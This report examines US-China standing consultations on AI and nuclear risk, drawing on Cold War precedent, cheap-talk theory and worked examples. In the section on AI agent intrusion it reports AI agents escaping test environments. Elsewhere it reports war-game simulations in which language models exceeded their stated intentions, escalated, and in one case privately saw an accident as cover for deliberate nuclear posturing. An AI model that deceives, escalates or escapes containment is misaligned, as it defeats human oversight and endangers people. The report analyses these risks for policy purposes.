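# Standing Government Consultations on AI and Nuclear Risk: How to Design Them and What They Achieve

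## What standing consultations between governments are

A standing consultative mechanism is a body or channel that two governments agree to use regularly to raise questions with each other on a defined subject. Rivals set them up for subjects where misjudging the other side could do serious harm, such as missile tests, close passes between warships, or a fault in a military network that looks like sabotage. Allies also set them up, for different reasons.

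The United States and the Soviet Union set up one such body, the Standing Consultative Commission, to handle questions about their new missile agreements. The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Standing Consultative Commission* (1972) required its commissioners to meet at least twice a year and allowed either of them to call an extra session. The commission closed its 55th session in August 1997, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *ABM Treaty Demarcation Agreement* (1997), more than five years after the Soviet Union broke up. A consultation is "standing" when it continues like this, with regular meetings whether or not anything has gone wrong, so officials can raise even small concerns.

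These mechanisms often produce confidence-building measures, which are agreed practices that make intentions easier to read without limiting weapons. Advance notice of a missile test is the usual example. Russia has agreements on such notice with both the United States and China, but the United States and China have none with each other. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, lists talks on one among the useful steps the two countries could take. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan 2026) describes confidence-building measures as voluntary and non-binding. That is a little narrow, since governments have written some of them into formal agreements, but Lonergan is right to distinguish them from arms control, because neither side gives up weapons and the balance of power doesn't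 change.

### Summits, negotiations, hotlines and unofficial talks

Leaders at a summit can quickly settle matters that their officials could not settle in a year, and they can create a standing mechanism, but officials have to carry out its work. In September 2026 President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met for three days in Washington and agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on working-level contact as an attempt to make the two leaders' personal diplomacy more durable. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' endorsement yields "a channel rather than a process" unless government agencies can evaluate AI models, define thresholds and authorise follow-through.

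A treaty negotiation ends when governments sign a text or fail to agree on one, and a standing body takes up the questions that come afterwards. A Department of State analysis of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted missile defences, says the commission would consider questions arising under the treaty while the two governments negotiated separately about offensive arms. In practice the two kinds of work overlap. At the commission's 55th session in 1997, delegates finished detailed negotiations on which defences the treaty covered.

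A hotline works only if somebody picks up. In February 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, Chinese officials refused to take their American counterparts' calls. AsiaOne's *US, China security experps propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) cites the episode and reports an explanation from Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. If Freeman is right, better equipment would not have helped. Regular meetings might help somewhat, because both sides can use them to agree in advance on who may answer and what that person may say.

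Diplomats also sort talks by how official they are, using a vocabulary that grew from the phrase "track two diplomacy", which the American diplomat Joseph Montville coined in 1981. NTI's *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained* gives the current meanings:

- Track 1 is official diplomacy, directly between governments.
- Track 1.5 brings government representatives together with outside experts in a less formal setting. A US-China dialogue on nuclear weapons ran on this basis from 2004 to 2019, first under the Center for Strategic and International Studies and later under the Pacific Forum, both research organisations.
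- Track 2 is conversation between non-governmental experts, with no direct government involvement.

The middle category is hard to define because officials sometimes attend in a private capacity and private experts sometimes arrive with something close to instructions. A current example is the China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue, which held its third meeting in Beijing in August 2026. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) lists Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks, and American participants including the Asia Society.

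Unofficial talks can keep a line open when officials are not speaking, and participants can say things their governments cannot or will not say. But these talks carry no official weight, as the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) points out. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have convened a US-China dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and in September 2026 two of its participants, Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang, published proposals that included a hotline for AI incidents. Later that month the two presidents agreed on an incident channel. The timing suggests the proposals may have influenced the agreement but does not show that they did, and AsiaOne reports that neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. This report counts only official (track 1) talks as standing consultations, because a think tank cannot answer for a government's military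 actions.

### Five types

Official mechanisms come in several forms.

| Type | Example | What it does | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty commission | Standing Consultative Commission (US-Soviet, 1972) | Takes up questions about how each side is carrying out an agreement | A commissioner and a deputy from each government, with staff |
| Review meeting between armed forces | Meetings under the Incidents at Sea Agreement (US-Soviet, 1972) | Goes over dangerous encounters between ships and aircraft | Naval officers from both sides |
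| Notification centre or emergency line | US-China military crisis hotline | Lets one side explain or ask about an event while it is happening | The two defence establishments |
| Policy dialogue | US-China AI Dialogue (agreed in 2026) | Exchanges views on the risks and benefits of a technology | Senior civilian officials |
| Consultation between allies | US-South Korea Nuclear Consultative Group (2023) | Plans how the allies would consult and act in a nuclear crisis | Defence officials, with diplomats and intelligence staff |

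A treaty commission is vulnerable because it depends on its treaty, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, as the archive entry *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* records. Naval agreements have spread more widely. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists eleven other NATO members that followed the American example by signing similar agreements with Moscow.

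The allied type is in the table mainly for comparison. South Korea wants to know how and when the United States would use nuclear weapons in its defence, and the Nuclear Consultative Group exists to work that out, not to find out whether either ally is about to attack the other. The White House's *Joint Press Statement on Nuclear Consultative Group Meeting* (2023) describes it as an "enduring bilateral consultative body", and it has continued since the presidents who created it, Joe Biden and Yoon Suk Yeol, left office. It held its sixth meeting in Seoul in June 2026, according to the *Joint Press Statement on the Sixth Nuclear Consultative Group Meeting* (2026) from USFK, the American command in South Korea. The U.S. Department of Defense's *USA-ROK Nuclear Consultative Group Fact Sheet* (2025) lists the group's work as including exercises and simulations, procedures for consulting in a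 crisis, and dedicated secure communications systems. Rivals rarely develop such extensive arrangements, but they need some of the same ones.

Governments can also combine types. The package from the September 2026 summit has three parts: the AI Dialogue, an incident channel (a dedicated line for telling the other government quickly about a dangerous event and answering its questions), and a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries. The dialogue's name differs between the two governments' readouts (their published accounts of the meeting). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency, calls it a dialogue on artificial intelligence, while the American readout, which Lonergan quotes, calls it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue".

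### Nuclear command and the two meanings of nuclear security

Nuclear command and control means the people, sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and order their use. In rough outline, satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and radars track the missile. Officers judge whether the signal is real and, if they think it is, brief the leader. If the leader decides to use nuclear weapons, a coded order goes to the crews of missiles, submarines and bombers. There is little time for all this, because a missile fired from one continent to another arrives in about half an hour.

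The chain must still work under attack, or an enemy might be tempted to strike first at the leaders and their communications. It must also never produce a launch on a false alarm, and these two requirements conflict. Interference with any part of the chain is alarming in itself, because a country about to strike would have good reason to blind its victim first.

People use "nuclear security" to mean two things. One is nuclear risk reduction, or measures that lower the chance of nuclear use by accident, misreading or escalation. The other is nuclear material security, which means protecting warheads, fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion), facilities and weapons knowledge from theft, sabotage and misuse. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) runs dialogues on both. Its Global Dialogue on Nuclear Security Priorities, which began in 2014, covers the security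 of materials stored in 22 countries, while a separate US-Russian expert dialogue covers cyber threats to the two countries' weapons and related systems.

Nuclear use is a harder agenda item than the security of nuclear materials. Both governments fear that materials will be stolen, so each benefits when the other guards them well. In talks about nuclear use, the governments fear each other, and a frank answer may expose a weakness in a government's own forces. Much of this discussion, when it occurs, takes place in strategic stability dialogues, which are talks between nuclear rivals about forces, doctrine and technologies that could give either side a reason to strike first. The US-Russian dialogue has stalled, and NTI finds few channels anywhere for discussing the risks that arise when cyber operations, space systems and AI interact with nuclear forces.

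### Why AI is on the agenda

Part of the reason is that armed forces want AI. Lonergan writes that they want it for analysing intelligence, recommending targets, supporting commanders' decisions and running command systems. Its ability to sort data also makes it attractive for warning of an attack. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute sees signs that both the United States and China are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and nuclear-related systems. If AI filters the sensor data before a person sees it, that person may keep the final say and still act on a machine's mistake.

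The governments' answer so far is the human control commitment, a political statement that people, not AI, will decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi made it in November 2024. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two years later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported a wider version, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This version is imprecise, because in a single sentence Bessent said humans would be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes but ruled out autonomy only for "major military actions". Jiang had already urged the two countries to define "meaningful human control" together, so that they could not use the same words for different levels of autonomy.

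Private companies are the other part of the reason. They build most frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, and a model can do damage across a border without any official having ordered it. Sisson worries that an autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the affected country would struggle to tell whether this was an accident or an attack. If the target were a nuclear command network, that country might have only minutes to decide. Automated defences add to the danger because one side's software may respond to suspicious activity, the other side may read the response as an attack, and both may escalate before a person has looked at the logs. If the model belongs to a company, the government that the affected country contacts may not know what happened either.

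That is the argument for a communication line on which one government can tell another that an event was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Bessent has described the AI Dialogue in similar terms, as a way for the US and China to avoid misunderstandings, share methods of testing models, and alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

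### The order of decisions

A person who has to set up such a mechanism faces eight decisions. They overlap, but this order avoids most of the backtracking.

1. The problem. Some misunderstandings yield to explanation. A government that has read its rival correctly, and dislikes what it read, needs something other than a consultation.
2. The founding text, which fixes the subject, the representatives, the minimum number of meetings and the right to call an extra one.
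3. The rules of conduct, together with a regular date for reviewing how both sides have kept them.
4. The alert line. It comes after the rules because the officers on duty have to know which events to report, and whether they may answer a question without waiting for the leadership.
5. The agenda for ordinary sessions.
6. The people, who should follow from the agenda. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to talk about AI, Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, a mismatch that Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes.
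7. Survival in a crisis. Governments that fall out may stop taking calls, as in the balloon episode, so the designer has to settle early which contacts should continue regardless.
8. The test of success. It comes last in the order of work, but the two sides need to choose it before the first session, while they can still record what each of them believes about the other. Without that record, nobody can check later whether the beliefs became more accurate.

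## Deciding which misunderstandings talks can correct

Before two governments draft anything, they need to know which misunderstandings they want to correct. These may be about facts, intentions, or what an agreed word or rule means.

A misunderstanding about facts calls for a fast exchange of data. If a radar station stops working, for example, an enemy may have attacked it or a contractor may have installed a bad update. Somebody usually holds logs or other records that would show which happened.

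Intentions leave no such record. Robert Jervis's *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) describes a state's intentions as the ways it feels it will act in a wide range of future situations, and says these are rarely specific plans. If a diplomat asks what a government would do about a blockade, its officials may not know. Even if they do, the diplomat still needs some reason to believe their answer.

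Even people within one government can understand the same phrase differently. On 27 November 1941 Washington told General Short, who commanded at Pearl Harbor, to expect "hostile action" at any moment. Washington meant an attack from outside, but Short, who was mainly worried about sabotage, thought it meant sabotage. Two governments that agree on "human control" through interpreters could make the same mistake much more easily. Differences over what a term means are probably the easiest misunderstandings for ordinary meetings to correct, because officials can compare definitions when there is no crisis and neither side has to admit to anything.

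Talking does not remove a real conflict of interest. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, argues that war can occur even when both sides see each other accurately. Japan's leaders in 1941 overestimated their chances, but he doubts that this was decisive, because they saw giving up control of China as equivalent to giving up national survival. Accurate perception can even make war start sooner. Jervis writes that Britain and France would have fought much earlier if they had understood Hitler.

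Commitment problems can also cause war between fully informed states. James Fearon explains in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that two states may both prefer a deal to a war and still fail to make one, because one of them would have an incentive to break it later. A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies this argument to AI and concludes that commitment problems in particular could lead to a pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. A government that expects to be helpless once its rival has superintelligence has little reason to rely on promises the rival makes now.

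A rough test is to ask whether one government would still object to an event if it knew everything the other knows about it. If it would, the two governments need a bargain, and a consultation can at most show them that they need one.

### Why rivals disbelieve each other

Part of the reason is that decision-makers fit new information into the beliefs they already hold. Jervis cites an experiment in which people took longer to recognise playing cards with suits and colours reversed, and sometimes mistook them for normal ones. He thinks relying on existing beliefs can be rational, because someone with good grounds to think a rival is aggressive should be suspicious when that rival is reassuring.

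The errors also tend to be systematic. Jervis suggests that governments see other states as more hostile, centralised and disciplined than they are. In the late 1880s Germany and the United States tried to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the spot behaved provocatively. Each government assumed that its own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy. An AI agent run by a private company is an extreme case of an agent on the spot, and a foreign government would be inclined to read its actions as official policy too.

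Even rational leaders can have reason to disbelieve each other. Fearon argues that such leaders cannot simply tell each other what they would fight for because each side has private information about its strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. In his model, one state chooses how much to demand, and the other can first announce which interests it would defend. If the second state loses nothing by making the announcement, it does best to say whatever produces the smallest demand, however willing it really is to fight. The first state knows this and ignores the announcement.

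Fearon finds the same thing in July 1914, when a true Russian warning had little effect. On 21 July, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not stand for military action against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the listener cannot check it. Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much cheap talk can convey in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In their model, the better-informed side divides the range of possible facts into blocks and reports only which block the truth falls in.

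Suppose, for example, that one government's software has damaged another's network. The damage is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the victim wants to respond in exact proportion to it. The responsible government knows the damage and wants a response 0.1 lower. If the victim believed exact figures, the responsible government would understate them all, so the victim does not believe them. The victim can still believe a choice between two words, "minor" for damage below 0.7 and "serious" for damage above it. It responds to "minor" with 0.35 and to "serious" with 0.85, the middle of each range. At damage of exactly 0.7, the responsible government wants a response of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by using the wrong word on either side of 0.7. If the governments' preferred responses differ by 0.25 or more, the victim cannot learn anything even from the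 two words.

Talk conveys more when the two sides want similar things. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2024), talk can reveal everything when the two sides have common interests, and reveals nothing useful when their interests are fully opposed. Nuclear rivals are somewhere in between, depending on the subject. Their interests are nearly the same on preventing accidental war, and nearly opposite on whether one side's missiles could survive a first strike.

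### What makes a message believable

Costly signals are one way to make a state's claims more believable. Fearon argues that a signal of resolve is informative only if a less resolved state might not want to send it. His examples include mobilising troops, signing alliance treaties and making public commitments that would embarrass a leader who broke them. Several of these are dangerous in themselves, and he notes that costly signals may even increase the risk of war. To reassure a rival, a state instead has to do something that would put it at a disadvantage if it were planning to attack, such as shutting down the system that caused the intrusion or handing over the means of blocking it.

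Talks can also correct misunderstandings better when each side can check the other's messages. As *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains, theorists have mostly studied two extremes: cheap talk, in which the sender can lie freely, and verifiable disclosure, in which it can withhold information but not lie. Real consultations fall between the two, and designers can move them towards disclosure by having the sides agree in advance which records each will produce. Once both sides know that an innocent state could produce a certain log, a refusal to produce it becomes informative.

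Repeated dealings give the sender a reputation to lose, and Fearon allows that statements can become credible if the two states deal with each other repeatedly in sufficiently similar situations. Regular meetings provide the repetition, but similar situations are harder to arrange, because a government may be truthful about small incidents so that its rival will believe it about a large one.

A simulation in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) illustrates this. Three language models from 2025 played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On every turn, each model announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match. At low stakes, Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced 84% of the time. It went further than announced in 70% of its actions at the middle levels of escalation and 60% at the upper levels, and its opponents did not adjust. The games are not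 direct evidence about governments, but a human diplomat could follow the same strategy of keeping their word at low stakes and exceeding their stated intentions as a crisis escalates.

### What a notice is worth: a worked example

Suppose a government finds a serious intrusion in the network that carries its missile warnings. It puts the chance that the other government did this deliberately at 30%. The other government can send a notice saying that the intrusion was unintended. Assume that an innocent state sends such a notice 80% of the time and an attacker 20%. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives these results:

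- After a notice, the chance of a deliberate attack is (0.30 × 0.20) ÷ (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 0.06 ÷ 0.62, or about 10%.
- After silence, it is (0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.24 ÷ 0.38, or about 63%.

If attackers and innocent states send notices equally often, the figure stays at 30% whether or not a notice arrives. A designer should therefore worry less about how sincere a notice sounds than about how easily an attacker could send the same one. Suppose the agreed form of notice includes records that the victim can check, and that innocent states supply them 60% of the time but attackers only 5%. A complete notice then lowers the estimated chance of an attack to about 3%.

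The starting belief also matters. In a severe crisis, the victim might start at 70%, and the original notice would lower that only to about 37%, which is still above the 30% starting point in the calm case.

Silence is alarming in this example only because innocent states usually report. If the channel were new, and innocent states used it 20% of the time and attackers 5%, a notice would still cut the chance to about 10%, but silence would raise it only to about 34%. A habit of reporting therefore makes a missing report more alarming. This is a problem when the intruding software belongs to a company, because an innocent government may stay silent simply because it hasn't found out yet. Sending an early message that says "we are looking into it", followed by evidence, seems better than waiting for a full account.

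The example also shows a limit of incident channels. The channel helps the victim tell cases apart, but if the victim has the rates right, its average suspicion is still 30% across the 62% of cases where a notice arrives and the 38% where none does.

### A false alarm from an AI-aided warning system

In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a computerised warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites the case and warns that armed forces could lose this kind of human judgment as they rely more on AI for early warning.

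American planning shows how this reliance could develop. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a Pentagon strategy for connecting command systems in three parts, called "sense", "make sense" and "act". AI is used mainly in the second, to organise and analyse incoming data, and one of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and control. An officer in Petrov's position might then see an AI system's conclusion instead of the kind of signal Petrov saw. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* adds that AI models often sound confident when they are wrong.

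This evidence concerns plans and the general behaviour of AI models, and it includes no false nuclear alarm caused by AI. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) expects that AI could also bring benefits by improving early warning and crisis management. Herbert Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) sees gains in planning and predictive maintenance, provided that people keep exercising their judgment in critical decisions. The human control commitment covers only part of the problem because, as the defence publication War on the Rocks points out, preventing AI from taking control of nuclear weapons does little to prevent unintended launches.

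A consultation cannot do much in the half hour of a missile's flight. If a warning system indicates a launch, the suspected country will deny it whether or not it has attacked. The two sides therefore have to talk beforehand. They can give notice of tests that might look like attacks and explain how many independent sensors must agree before officers treat a warning as real. NTI proposes that each country conduct its own periodic "fail-safe" reviews of the risks AI poses to its nuclear weapons and their components. A government could describe the scope of its review to the other side and keep the findings secret. Doing so would correct some wrong beliefs about procedure, but it would not prevent sensor failures.

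### Machine advice and a short decision time

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the best recent experiment on trust in machine advice, though the task did not involve nuclear weapons. The experimenters asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile within 10 or 7 seconds. The cadets then received a recommendation labelled as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries.

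In the easier rounds, where people could check the AI's advice by eye, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its recommendation in 3.9% of trials and members of the public did so in 9%. Those shares include trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the estimates after adjusting for other differences are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Both groups rejected correct advice far more often, in about 45% of trials.

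This complicates the usual worry that officers will obey the machine, because distrust can also be deadly. Kahn and colleagues recall that when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. Encouragingly, cadets switched nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested. But the cadets are students and were not under attack. The experiment also did not test whether people fail to act when a machine gives no alarm, which could be the more serious error in a warning centre.

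The evidence that AI advice might be aggressive comes from simulations. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an earlier war game in which five language models each chose among 27 options over a simulated 14-day crisis. All were prone to sudden escalation, but results varied considerably by model. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2's median peak on a 1,000-point escalation scale was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one, though Payne cautions that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways.

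Talks between governments could let the two sides compare how they train people to question machine advice and discuss how quickly each expects to decide, but they will not change how an officer reacts to a screen. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* quotes the retired American general John Shanahan as warning that greatly accelerated nuclear decisions would be destabilising, although some uses of AI might have the opposite effect. A working contact on the other side also gives the officer a source of information besides the machine, if there is time to use it.

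### An AI agent's intrusion into a sensitive network

Four companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI) admitted during the summer of 2026 that AI agents had got out of the closed environments in which the companies were testing the agents' hacking skills, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank. In CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler ask what would happen if an AI system launched a cyberattack against the wrong target. An escape into a nuclear command network is so far hypothetical.

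In Payne's simulation, the game occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one, and only that model knew this was an accident. Such accidents occurred in 86% of matches, but that figure reflects a rule of the game and is no forecast for real crises. In two of the three cases where a model reached all-out nuclear war, an accident had raised an already extreme choice to the maximum. Opponents could not distinguish accidents from deliberate moves, even though every model made a public statement each turn. One model privately remarked that its accident, unknown to its rival, could provide cover for deliberate nuclear posturing.

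Consultation can help more here than on any of the other paths, because the misunderstanding is about facts and the two governments' interests are close. A government whose company has lost control of an agent wants the victim to know that. The two sides can agree beforehand on what a notice should contain, such as the addresses the agent used, when it was stopped, and a contact for technical questions. Marion Messmer (2026) of Chatham House, a British research institute, suggests that Washington and Beijing add AI emergencies to their crisis communication protocols and to their exercises. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* warns that AI-generated disinformation could degrade crisis communication, so the two governments would also need a way to authenticate messages.

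### A wrong belief that the other side has automated its launch decisions

Specialists disagree about whether any government would let a machine decide on a launch. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that some nuclear powers probably would not keep to a rule against it. It cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the decision and suggests that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely to hand over the decision and presents arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed as greater concerns.

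Governments can misread each other even if neither has automated anything. A government that believes its rival's missiles would launch on a computer's judgment has to fear false alarms as well as the rival's decisions. In a bad enough crisis, it might start to think war is inevitable. Jervis argued in 1988 that this belief is especially dangerous when command systems are vulnerable, because striking first may then look somewhat better than waiting.

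A government may also have a reason to leave the belief uncorrected. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) which found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because automation reduces human control. A state that wants its threats to frighten people may prefer to stay vague.

This makes a bare promise of human control weak evidence, and an outsider cannot verify it by counting missiles. A format that Messmer proposes for strategic talks in general would help here. One government presents its assessment of the other's AI systems and the risks it sees in them, and the other comments or corrects. The first government learns which of its fears the other is willing to discuss, and the second learns how its forces look from outside. CNAS would like working-level experts to establish what implementing human control means in concrete terms. They could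 begin by identifying the steps a person must take between a warning and an order, and checking whether both governments use "decision" to mean the same step. None of this proves that no machine is involved, but a detailed false account is harder to keep consistent over several years of meetings than a single false sentence.

### When talks help a deceiver

A serious objection is that consultation gives a dishonest government a place to lie. In July 1914, Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg pretended to go along with British proposals for a mediation conference because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. As a result, Fearon writes, the British foreign secretary may not have grasped the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when backing down had become harder. An honest diplomat is not a safeguard either, since Jervis notes that Germany and Japan sometimes misinformed their own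 ambassadors to deceive their enemies more effectively.

CNAS considers a related criticism, that diplomacy encourages accommodating Beijing, and replies that the United States can also use talks to give firm warnings about how it would respond. That is a fair answer about deterrence, but it does little to address deception, and CNAS acknowledges that Beijing has complied poorly with a 2015 cybersecurity deal.

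In the worked example, the damage comes from the victim misjudging how often attackers send notices. If attackers send them 80% of the time but the victim believes the figure is 20%, a notice lowers the victim's suspicion to 10% when it should have stayed at 30%. This error matters only if it changes what the victim does. So the objection holds when an attacker can send the same message as easily as an innocent state can, the receiver relaxes before checking it, the delay helps the attacker, and the attacker does not expect to need its reputation afterwards.

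A denial from a government about to launch a nuclear first strike deserves almost no weight, because that government has little reason to protect its credibility at the next meeting. A government has much more to lose by lying about a runaway AI agent, because it may have to explain another one next year.

The two governments can also agree that a notice obliges the sender to answer questions but does not oblige the receiver to stand down. While it checks, the receiver can disconnect the affected network, switch to a backup and keep its forces at their current readiness, none of which threatens an innocent sender. Asking about a particular server would show the sender what the receiver has detected, so officials need to decide before any incident which questions they are prepared to ask.

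## Writing the founding text and setting up the body

The US-Soviet Standing Consultative Commission of 1972 is the best model for a founding text, because many of its papers are now public and it had both good and bad years. The record still has gaps. Everard suggests in *Standing Consultative Commission on Arms Limitation* that the secrecy that may have helped the commission work also hides much of what it did.

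### The mandate

In 1969, in the first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), American and Soviet negotiators agreed that they would probably need a permanent body to look after any agreement they reached, according to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976). They wrote its founding text in three layers. Article XIII of the ABM Treaty, signed in May 1972, lists the body's functions. A short memorandum of December 1972 covers its membership, sets a minimum of two sessions a year and names Geneva as the meeting place. Nine brief regulations, which the two commissioners could amend themselves, followed in May 1973. This layering is worth copying because it lets procedures change without a new treaty.

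The commission also looked after the Interim Agreement of 1972, which froze the number of launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), and a 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) reprints the founding texts with a State Department account of each complaint, and with testimony from the first two American commissioners, Sidney Graybeal and Robert Buchheim. Article XIII gives the commission seven functions:

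- (a) To consider questions about compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". The second phrase is the valuable one, since it let a government ask about something odd without first making an accusation.
- (b) To provide, voluntarily, information that either side thinks necessary for confidence. In one case American officials showed the Soviets before-and-after photographs of a missile defence site in Montana that they had dismantled.
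- (c) To consider unintended interference with "national technical means", the satellites and other sensors with which each side watched the other. The treaty banned deliberate interference, so this heading was for accidents. In 1975 American analysts looked into reports that the Soviets had blinded US satellites, and concluded that the cause was fires along broken gas pipelines.
- (d) To consider changes in the strategic situation that affect the treaty, a heading wide enough for a new technology.
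- (e) To agree on procedures and dates for dismantling weapons. Buchheim said that work on carrying out the agreements took up far more of the commission's time than complaints did.
- (f) To consider ways of making the treaty more viable, including amendments. The commission carried out the treaty's first five-year review in 1977.
- (g) To consider further limits on strategic arms. In practice the two governments left this to the SALT negotiators, and Graybeal thought they were right to keep the two bodies separate.

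### Members, meetings and secrecy

Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy, an executive secretary and as many advisers as it liked. In the 1970s the American commissioner was a civilian with a general or admiral as deputy, while the Soviet commissioner was a general with a civilian deputy. The American team also included a senior intelligence officer, who advised the others on how to avoid revealing their intelligence sources.

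Each of the first eight sessions lasted two to eleven weeks. Commissioners gave advance notice of their topics when they could, but either could raise any matter within the mandate without warning. They could also write to each other between sessions.

The declassified minutes in the CIA's *US/USSR Standing Consultative Commission* (1974) show how dull checks on wording prevented possible disputes about what the words meant. At 10:30 p.m. on 18 June 1974, the Soviet deputy telephoned Graybeal, of the US delegation, to say that Moscow had sent word. Half an hour later, the Soviets handed over new wording on where each side could dismantle old missile submarines. Graybeal added the words "or destruction", checked that the Soviet "plants" meant the same as the American "major shipyards", and put on record that the Atlantic coast of the United States included the Gulf coast. The two teams met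 again at 2:15 a.m. to initial the texts. Graybeal proposed telling the press how long the meetings had lasted but not when they took place, to avoid speculation.

The eighth regulation made the proceedings private and barred the commission from publishing them unless both commissioners agreed. Graybeal testified that this did not give the commission a veto over the governments, and Washington told six congressional committees about any understandings the commission reached. Buchheim thought privacy was a large part of the commission's success. The Soviets would tolerate almost any language in private, including the word "cheating", but not in public.

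Privacy made the commission harder to defend at home. Senator Edmund Muskie complained that people were more likely to believe a specific charge than a general assurance that the commission had dealt with everything. Privacy was also hard to maintain. In a record in the Ford Library, Henry Kissinger complains that Senator Jackson was using ambiguities in the first agreement to build a case against the next one. Moscow objected to press leaks in 1975, and again in 1978 after Washington published a paper on compliance.

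### How Washington prepared a question

American intelligence agencies reported what they had seen, and policy officials judged whether it might break an agreement. A working group from several agencies then wrote the options, and the president decided whether to raise the matter. The commissioner worked from instructions the president had approved.

There were no written criteria for choosing questions. Buchheim's rules of thumb were to avoid exposing intelligence sources, leave out trivial matters, and ask only about things connected with the terms of an agreement. Graybeal wanted to establish the facts first and then complain promptly. Senator John Glenn doubted this would happen, because a president who had just spent months selling a treaty to the country would not want to report that the other side was breaking it. Graybeal replied that an unanswered question would fester and undermine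 the agreement. Delays did occur. The Soviets first tested the SS-19 missile in April 1973, but Washington did not raise it until early 1975, partly because analysts needed time to measure the missile and partly because officials could not agree on how to approach the issue.

### Three complaints and their outcomes

In 1973 the United States saw the Soviets building silos of an unfamiliar design at several missile bases. If the silos were for ICBMs, they broke the freeze. The Soviets answered that the silos were hardened posts for controlling launches. Discussion continued through 1975 and 1976 while American intelligence gathered more evidence, and in early 1977 the United States closed the matter after concluding that the Soviet answer was true. This is the clearest case of the commission correcting a wrong suspicion, though the new intelligence probably did as much to correct it as the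 talks did.

A harder case concerned the radar of the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft system. The ABM Treaty banned testing such radars "in an ABM mode", meaning against long-range missiles. According to a White House briefing in the Ford Library, from April 1974 the Soviets routinely ran what looked like an SA-5 radar during missile tests. They might have been taking a first step towards turning the SA-5 into a missile defence, or only measuring their own tests. The United States had announced in 1972 that it would not object to radars used for measurement or range safety, and the Soviets relied on this exemption when they denied any violation. Soon after the United States complained, the activity stopped, as Washington wanted, without the Soviets admitting anything. It is impossible to tell from this whether the complaint worked or the tests were simply over.

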